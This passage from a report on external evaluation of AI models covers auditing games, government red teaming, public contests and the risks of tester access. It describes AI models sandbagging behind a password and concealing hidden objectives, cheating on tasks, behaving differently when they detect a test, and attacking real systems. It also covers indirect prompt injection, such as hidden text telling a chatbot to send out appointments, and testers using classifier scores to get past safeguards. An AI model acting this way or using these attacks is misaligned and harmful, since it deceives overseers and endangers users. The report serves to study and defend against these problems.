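In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams had different access, but with only four of them, the one failure could also be due to skill or luck.

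UK AISI and its partners set investigators a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their abilities during tests. One of these, Cedar, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The team also gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

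The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and trusted Cedar, which was dishonest, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators did not trust them. In a second phase, the investigators could train the models. They then identified Cedar as dishonest and classified two of the five models correctly.

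That gain is small, and training access may not explain all of it, because the second phase also gave the team 80 more person-hours. In later analysis, however, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Human teams are scarce and can't repeat the same auditing exercise, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. Their study is the nearest thing yet to a large replication. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5%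 of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make a model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models gave false confessions. In some cases, though, internals gave the investigator the clue it needed. It found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with a good black-box tool.

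These results do not show that the public's access is enough, because the best black-box tools rely on features that many public chatbots lack. They let testers write the start of the model's reply, make the model write the user's side of a conversation, or remove the chat format. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with models trained to keep a secret. Writing the start of the reply worked best, and white-box methods helped less.

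How testers use a tool also matters. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for raw text completion, it did about as well as with chat alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. It reached the 58.0% with the same access once a second model generated varied inputs for it. A developer could therefore give a tester white-box access and see no benefit because the tester has no good way to use it.

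It is unclear how far this applies to real faults. Narrow training of the kind Sheshadri and colleagues used may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they would be on real faults. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert might have learned more from the same internal evidence. Their main results also come from a single base model.

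Newer tools may do better because they translate activations into sentences. An auditor often receives a retrained copy of a model, and building a new translator for each copy would cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the original model's translator would still work. Researchers had trained twelve models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The translations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The same text produced different answers for models with different secrets, which suggests that the translator was not just guessing from the surrounding words.

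In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested similar translators on auditing tasks, such as telling whether a model had been influenced by a misleading hint or had silently made something up. Their changes improved the results and reduced false claims, but training a translator for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks. An auditor would still want to confirm a translator's output another way.

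### What government testers found

Companies' accounts of government testing provide more evidence about real products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found with non-public access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, the internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including ways for harmful material to pass in or out without triggering moderation.

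Anthropic gave its government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the live scores from the classifiers that block harmful conversations. The testers could use the scores to see whether each change to an attack brought it closer to getting through. They found several general-purpose ways around the classifiers. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have fixed only that one example.

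UK AISI agrees that its tests benefited from this access, and NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, confirms that security improved as a result. But nobody had an equally skilled team attack the same safeguards with only public access for comparison. The companies also chose which findings to describe, and had reason to present the partnership as a success.

OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users without this access would find some of the failures much harder to reach. Developers still have reason to worry about these failures, because attackers have far longer than testers to find them. OpenAI fixed several of them before anyone learned how long an outsider would need.

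CAISI's main finding may have depended more on skill than on access. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, CAISI could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access helped the team understand the system, but the team succeeded by combining conventional computer security with knowledge of AI, and an outside expert could have tried the same approach on the public product.

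### How long testers get

Outside testers had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues think that even three weeks is usually only enough to find the obvious problems. In that time, testers can run methods they already have, but they can rarely design new ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat failed tests. Four people working a 40-hour week put in 160 person-hours, the same amount Taylor and colleagues' investigators had when they misjudged four of five models. Those investigators could also prepare their methods beforehand. In the second phase, they ran out of time to try their most effective method on hacking, the other sandbagging model's hidden skill, where it would probably have revealed the sandbagging.

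The time given to outside evaluators varied widely in 2026. METR spent three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March, reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. It had a month to study the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic was to provide the model later, too late for testers to help change the safeguards it launched with.

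Longer tests have a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that testers assess a different version from the one the company releases. OpenAI and UK AISI avoided this problem by working in rounds from May to August 2025. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again.

Extra days may not help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results from one Claude model for this reason, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Apollo would need more realistic tests, or a way to detect test awareness from the model's internals.

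### Adopting the developer's view

Testers with deep access spend weeks reading a company's documents and talking to its staff, and they may come to share its assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows that private information can change a tester's mind in either direction. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or softened several objections as a result. But after learning how training had changed since the previous model, METR decided that the older model's good behaviour offered little reassurance about the new one. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in one of its experiments, which made METR somewhat more suspicious of the others.

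The five passages Anthropic removed from the public version of its report had little influence on METR's conclusions, so in this case being able to ask questions mattered more than seeing the removed text.

METR acknowledges in a note in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the four companies, that its need for good relationships with them affected the study's design and some judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR also relies on what companies tell it. For example, it based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI said about how it had trained the model.

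The dispute over a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows both the value of access and its possible influence on judgement. METR (2026) had access to the model's raw reasoning, a version without some of its guardrails, and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

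METR was nevertheless reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questioned that reading. Apollo Research had found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, which could mean that it noticed tests less or that it had stopped writing down what it noticed. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

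A tester who learns that an objection was wrong ought to drop it, so not every change of mind is capture. Outsiders can judge a change for themselves if they can see what the tester thought beforehand. METR wrote one review of Anthropic's first draft and another after Anthropic had revised it, and the second review lists the objections METR dropped, including two it had rated significant.

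## Does a wide search find what a bounded test misses?

Open exercises have found faults that few planners would have listed, such as a chatbot's lack of information about one participant's home town in India. It is harder to say how many of these faults a bounded test would have missed, because open contests usually collect examples of failure and bounded tests usually measure failure rates. Neither seems well suited to finding long-range threats, and both are now complicated by models that may detect that they are being tested.

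### Contests and their rules

The DEF CON contest of August 2023 was one of three public events that Singh and colleagues followed. The others were the AI Democracy Projects, which involved local election officials, and Hack the Future Greenwood, which involved local community organisations. In most experiments of this kind, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that the developer can reduce the problem and test later models for it. Emily, the organiser who kept her instructions loose, chose a public competition because she thinks safety has to be "defined continuously by a broad range of people".

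Testers mostly carry out the third step by sending prompts, so even a search by thousands of people examines little beyond what the model writes. Yet safety researchers have long traced accidents such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle partly to routine human practices. A volunteer with a chat window can't discover that nobody at the hospital reads the chatbot's error reports. Public events also take place after the system is finished, so participants can judge it but no longer shape it. Singh and colleagues value these events partly because they teach people how AI systems fail, a benefit that a count of faults would leave out.

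OpenAI gave contestants white-box access in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It offered $500,000 in prizes, through the competition site Kaggle, for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. OpenAI argued that flaws which are "subtle, long-horizon, or deeply hidden" are best found by thousands of independent people, as Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, recounts. The company was interested in five kinds of fault:

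- exploiting flaws in how a task is scored or specified
- strategic deception and hidden motives
- underperforming on purpose, or noticing a test
- misusing tools or leaking data
- manipulating the written reasoning

Weedon, who has led red teaming at a games company, welcomed the challenge but questioned its choice of targets. The list covers how harm could come about but includes little about the harms themselves, and does not emphasise sexual images of children, misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Contestants also could not easily tell what counted as new, because it was unclear which faults OpenAI already knew about. Rewarding novelty gives nobody a reason to document a familiar but unsolved problem, such as poor performance in some languages, so the hospital's Somali speaker would probably have won nothing.

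OpenAI also published its own study of the worst that determined attackers could do with the models in biology and cybersecurity. This closed study and the open contest concentrated on different dangers, so their results could not show whether thousands of contestants were better than a small team at the same job.

Weedon also wanted to know whether the findings would lead to changes or only to documentation. OpenAI said that each new issue could become a reusable test and each new attack could inspire a stronger defence. If people have already downloaded a model, the findings mostly help protect the next release.

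### From chatbots to agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for several large developers, has run public contests since September 2024. In the first one, contestants broke models from every company involved. They often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually broke them within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, gave these figures in an interview with Kahn (2026) for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. They suggest a real difference between the models, although the time to a first success also depends on how many people attack each model and how skilled they are.

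On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest site, the Arena, with a competition about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while doing a task. For example, an attacker might put invisible text in a referral letter, telling the hospital's chatbot to send the day's appointments to an outside address. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new attack scenarios each week until 2 November.

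Gray Swan's public contest offers only models with their guardrails on. The company also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. In the public contest, participants can invent their own attacks, but the organisers choose the scenarios and decide what counts as a success. The public contest could reveal an unexpected way to hijack an appointment system, but would not reveal the bad advice about crushed tablets.

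The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents need more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to carry them out. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and he thinks that number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best contestants to work on tests for clients. Fredrikson believes that a student with no technical background could still become competent without years of experience.

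This weakens one argument for wide searches, at least for agents. A crowd helps most when its members notice different things, as patients with different languages and illnesses would. If an attack requires building a malicious website and configuring a test environment, most of the 15,000 may add little. But the lawyer's success is also a reason not to choose testers by their qualifications alone, because a company looking for security specialists would probably never have hired him.

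### Paying for people or for flaws

Prizes reward people who find something quickly. Through its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, Microsoft instead funded 18 university laboratories on six continents without setting research goals or requiring results. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its own tests when they require knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can fully reproduce this knowledge, and that outside expertise is in many cases essential. This is a notable concession from a large developer, but the announcement describes plans and funding and offers no findings to support it.

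The sums may be modest. One of the laboratories, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If every laboratory received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, slightly less than the prize pool for gpt-oss. A gift lets researchers spend months on a question that may yield no results, which few contestants can do. It also gives Microsoft less control over whether anyone tests its products.

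Zero Day Quest, a hacking competition that Microsoft runs for security researchers, has produced more definite results. WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*, a copy of a press release, reports that the company awarded $2.3 million that year. Participants came from more than 20 countries, ranged from high school students to college professors, and helped Microsoft find and fix more than 80 high-impact flaws in its cloud and AI products. Unusually, the figure covers repairs as well as discoveries, but it does not separate the AI flaws from the others. That distinction matters because Microsoft's engineers can often fix a cloud service by rewriting the faulty part, while a model's unwanted behavior may not come from any single part.

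### What a fixed test can measure

None of these exercises can show how often a model fails. That requires a fixed set of attempts and an agreed definition of failure. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran such a test in September 2026, and its staff describe it in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). They gave six models the same 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and marked as violations those that were offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

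The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%, or no more than 18 violations each. Each model faced the same prompts and the same definition of a violation, so the difference between 44% and 1% must come from the models or from errors by the judge, not from one model having attracted better attackers.

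Dividing a contest's successes by its attempts can be misleading because the result may not be comparable to a bounded test's rate. Suppose one contestant sends a model 500 different prompts and succeeds once. She posts the winning prompt in a chat group, and 400 others each use it once and succeed. There are now 401 successes in 900 attempts, a rate of 45%, but they all exploit the same flaw. If she hadn't shared the prompt, the rate would have been 0.2%. Contestants also move to whichever model is easiest to break, and they may not record their failures.

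Scale's scoring rules show how much a bounded test has to settle beforehand. When its graders assess a whole conversation, they first judge how harmful the user's request is without reading the answer, because a dangerous answer would make an ordinary question look malicious. Then they judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs a target. The two scores determine how serious the finding is. For example, a working scanner for security holes is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

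Without such rules, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for help with security are defending something. They write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The violation rates exclude these refusals, so they do not show which of the six models would be most useful to a hospital's security staff.

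Like other results of deliberate attacks, the rates don't predict everyday failures. They are also less precise for narrow questions than for the full set of 1,849 prompts. Eight capabilities and 20 tactics make 160 combinations, with about 12 prompts each if Scale spread them evenly. A model with no violations in 12 prompts could still have a true failure rate above 20% for that combination, by the reasoning behind the 3/*p* rule.

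A larger gap is that the list contains only single messages, while attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces or have a coding agent write and run the program. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models against both methods and having security experts judge what the agent built. A model with a rate below 1% on single messages could do much worse in those tests, and the 1,849 prompts would not reveal this.

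### Estimating what both teams missed

Testers can estimate how many faults remain by comparing two searches. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI testing, this method needs two teams working independently on the same version of a model.

Suppose the hospital hires two such teams. Team A finds 40 flaws, Team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of Team A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If Team B was equally likely to find any other flaw, its 30 findings are about 30% of the total:

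*N* ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, because it depends on an overlap of only 12 flaws. Even if all the assumptions hold, the total number of flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The least realistic assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. The chatbot might really have ten obvious flaws, which both teams find, and 300 obscure ones, of which Team A finds a tenth and Team B a fifteenth.

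| | Flaws that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 310 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but the chatbot has 310 flaws and 252 remain undiscovered. The ten obvious flaws make up most of the overlap, which makes both teams look more thorough than they were. If the hospital could separate the two groups, it would get the right answer for the obscure flaws, because 30 × 20 / 2 = 300, but just one more shared obscure flaw would reduce that estimate to 200.

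Two teams with different instructions can produce the opposite error. The hospital's volunteers and specialists might find few of the same flaws, and the formula would then greatly overestimate the total, even if each team had found nearly everything in its own area. The comparison makes sense only for flaws that both teams had a chance of finding. For the same reason, the method can't account for a flaw that neither team could have found, such as one that takes eleven weeks to appear.

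Contest organisers could use duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws remain unfound, and could collect them fairly cheaply. But if only the first report of a flaw can win a prize, people who find it later have little reason to report it. A small payment for independent duplicates would help, provided that contestants did not share their answers.

### Faults that take time

OpenAI argues plausibly that thousands of people would help to find long-horizon flaws, but the usual contest format discourages contestants from looking for them. A prize encourages them to choose easy targets, just as time pressure did for crowdworkers, because they can demonstrate a jailbreak in one conversation and move on to the next. Gray Swan's competition lasted about two weeks, which was too short for anyone to observe a chatbot's advice drifting over eleven weeks.

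Testers who know what to look for can simulate months of use quickly. A volunteer who suspected that the hospital's chatbot was learning to reassure patients too much could write three months of evening conversations in an afternoon and feed them in. Participants in the gpt-oss challenge had the weights and could have automated this kind of work. But someone has to suspect the drift first, and a crowd helps mainly by making that more likely.

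Longer investigations do better when they can go back over records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered outsiders' systems during security tests, and found three. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

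A contestant could not have done this, because it took the company's logs and a great deal of computing. It also took some luck, since staff noticed the missing transcripts only while collecting material for METR. The search covered an enormous amount of material but looked for only one kind of thing. A scan for internet addresses would miss the man with heart disease, whose conversations contain nothing unusual when read one at a time. To find him, the hospital would have to follow individual patients through the logs and check whether the advice had changed.

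Continued monitoring can catch some of what a test is too short to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods that the company uses together: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test their behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has limits. Monitoring helps with faults that are slow to appear because it doesn't stop after two weeks, but by the time it detects a fault in a released product, a patient may already have encountered it.

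### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

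A model may consider whether it is being tested and then behave as usual, so the 96% does not measure changed behaviour. Anthropic came closer to measuring this by examining the internals of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

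In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task built to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice also chose the added line because it seemed likely to be revealing.

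OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose of the test or a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

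The two experiments may be consistent. peralice added a line that announced a test and also stated that it measured behaviour. The second detail comes close to naming the test's purpose, the kind of hint that Hsu and Arnesen found to matter. But the studies used different models and tasks, so the newer Claude model may instead be more sensitive to any mention of testing.

Bounded tests lose some of their main strength, comparability, if one model recognises the test and another doesn't. On peralice's whole set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so part of its lead may have come from recognising the traps. Scale's prompts are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because a real attacker could send the same messages, and a model would have the same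 reasons to refuse them in use as in the test.

Open testing of a released product gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. The hospital's volunteers use the same page as its patients, and many of their questions are the same as patients would ask. Contestants in an artificial environment lose much of this advantage, even when the organisers try to make it realistic. Volunteers usually can't see the model's full reasoning or its internals, so they would have no way of knowing if the chatbot had identified them as possible testers. The specialists could look for signs of this, but their unusual questions also make it more likely to happen.

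*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was fake. The recommendation is based on UK AISI's investigation of an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had attacked real people's systems during a test and reasoned that they were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

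A fault found by a contestant keeps most of its value even when the model suspected a contest, because it shows something the model can do. A failure rate is less reliable in that case, because suspicion can raise or lower it. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare its test results with how the chatbot behaves with real patients. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between test and real-world behaviour for its own agents. Volunteers cannot make this comparison because they do not have records of real use.

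## What can leak when testers are let in

The hospital's specialists need the chatbot's logs and a version of it without filters. Developers have some reason to worry about giving outsiders access to such material, because models and company secrets have leaked several times. But most of the known leaks came through employees, customers or suppliers who were not testing for safety, and the leak that most resembled one by a tester did not require deep access. Security concerns therefore justify strict conditions on testing, and usually justify keeping a model's weights on the developer's own servers, but they rarely justify refusing access altogether.

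### Seven kinds of risk

The RUSI task force, whose findings Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, divided the dangers of outside testing into seven kinds.

- **Model theft** means getting a working copy of a model. A thief can copy the weights, or can train a new model on a large number of the original's answers, a method called distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about how a company trained its model to build a similar one.
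- **Model manipulation** means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor or removing its safety training.
- **Safety bypass** means getting round a model's safeguards without changing the model, by means of a jailbreak or of instructions hidden in a document.
- **Accidental exposure** is a leak that nobody intended.
- **Stolen credentials** let an intruder use a tester's account.
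- **Access that outlives its purpose** is an account or connection that still works after the test has ended.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other kinds of leak. A single incident can also involve more than one kind. If one of the hospital's specialists left a laptop on a train, whoever found it might get both a working password and a list of prompts that get past the chatbot's filters.

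The task force then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps considerably, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
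| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlives its purpose | Medium | – | High | – | – |

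A dash marks a combination that the task force considered not applicable. The full version also covers system settings, tools and computing infrastructure, for a total of eight types of access. Hurel and colleagues count six types in one place and seven in another, and seven is right if training data and test results count as one type.

The ratings come from three online workshops between October and December 2025 and from consultations with the task force's 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues didn't measure how often each kind of leak happens. They call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. Google, which supported the project, has its own models to protect, though Hurel and colleagues state that their views are not necessarily the company's.

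Because the ratings describe how an attack would work, they can overstate how much danger a tester adds. Queries rate high for safety bypass because a jailbreak consists of queries, but anyone can send prompts to a public model, so one more person doing so makes little difference. The rating matters much more for a version without safeguards, which the public never gets, but the table puts both versions in the same column. Some of the dashes are also hard to explain. Being able to read a model's weights a month after the contract ends looks at least as dangerous as still being able to query it, yet the task force gave it no rating.

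### Leaks so far

A clear example of research access going wrong is from February 2023, when Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. According to Hurel and colleagues, the researchers were to work on safety and security. Somebody then put the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, a term that fits Meta's role better than the uploader's. Meta could not stop the leak by closing an account because the researchers had complete copies of the model, which testers who work on a developer's servers do not have.

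In July 2025, Business Insider reported that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone online. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The contractor was helping to train the models, not testing them. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of access that lasts longer than needed, because an intruder could have kept returning to the folder unnoticed. The case seems better described as accidental exposure, since the folder should never have been public.

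A case from April 2026 is closer to what developers fear. Anthropic had announced that only a limited number of companies could test Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group reportedly used that person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, adds that the group guessed the model's location using details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

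This account depends largely on one anonymous source, although Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice.

If the account is accurate, an evaluator's access led to a leak, but the group could only use the model and, as far as anyone has reported, did not get a copy of it. Refusing testers white-box access would not have prevented this. Large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google also had access, and their staff might have let someone in too. The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of those staff could probably use the model. If the number were 2,000, ten outside testers would increase it by half a percent.

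Testers were not responsible for the task force's other main examples. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using automated queries to distil OpenAI's models, which required only the interface offered to customers. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's training data centres. Intruders stole login tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy large amounts of data belonging to customers of the software company Salesforce. In another example, outside researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker extract private files by hiding instructions in an email.

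Testing partners can also make mistakes that expose other people. The four 2026 incidents in which Claude entered outsiders' systems all happened in tests that were built by one Anthropic partner and should not have been connected to the internet.

### Controls, step by step

Suppose the hospital's specialists ask the company that built the chatbot's model for deeper access. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that start before anyone logs in, with the company screening the testers and checking how well their organisation protects its computers. Screening can exclude people with a worrying history, but it does little to stop someone who passes from later sharing a login with friends.

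Next, the company applies least privilege, which means each account can do only what its holder's task requires. A specialist who tests drug advice gets no access to training data, so a thief who steals her password gets none either. Charnock and colleagues also suggest separating duties so that, for example, one person requests a file and another approves its release. A physical security key makes a stolen password less useful, but it offers less protection against thefts like the one at Drift, because an intruder with a valid token may not need to log in.

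Session logs record who connected, which files they opened and what they did, but they help only if somebody reads them. A reviewer might look for thousands of similar queries, which could mean that someone is collecting answers to train a copy of the model. Red teaming also produces strange and repetitive queries, so the reviewer has to know what the testers agreed to do.

For the most sensitive material, the company can set up an environment from which nothing can be downloaded, or a reading room on its premises where staff escort visitors and ban outside devices from the wireless network. These measures are a strong defence against theft of the model's weights, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. They are weaker at preventing someone from rebuilding the model's capabilities, because a specialist who reads ten pages about a training method will remember the main points. Developers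 therefore also ask for confidentiality and non-compete clauses.

When the work ends, the testers' accounts expire automatically, and both sides go through a checklist to find any that remain open. The contract may also require the testers to destroy their data. Destruction is hard to verify, and it can leave the testers without the evidence they would need if the company later disputed a finding. They could preserve the evidence by leaving a sealed copy with someone both sides trust.

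Hurel and colleagues list controls for six of their seven risks and for weaponisation, but none for model manipulation, even though they rate it high for testers who can change a model. They mention fine-tuning in an isolated environment as a defence against safety bypass, and the same measure would work here. The developer can give the specialists a separate copy on its own servers and delete it afterwards, so that patients never use a copy in which a specialist has planted a backdoor. The access that looks most dangerous in the ratings may therefore be fairly easy to contain, as long as the altered model stays on those servers.

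The developer is responsible for every technical control on the list, while evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. A small evaluator may find its part difficult, because a team of four can't easily run the security department that a large company expects of its suppliers.

### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

Most of these controls protect the developer, but session logs can expose the tester because they may show the company every test question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular. If test questions end up in training data, even unintentionally, later models may score well because they have seen the questions before. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong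 evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

A company can promise not to keep the tester's questions, but the tester has to trust it. The alternative has been for the tester to run the model privately, but then the company must hand over the weights. A secure enclave, the protected hardware already mentioned, can hide the questions from the company and the weights from the tester.

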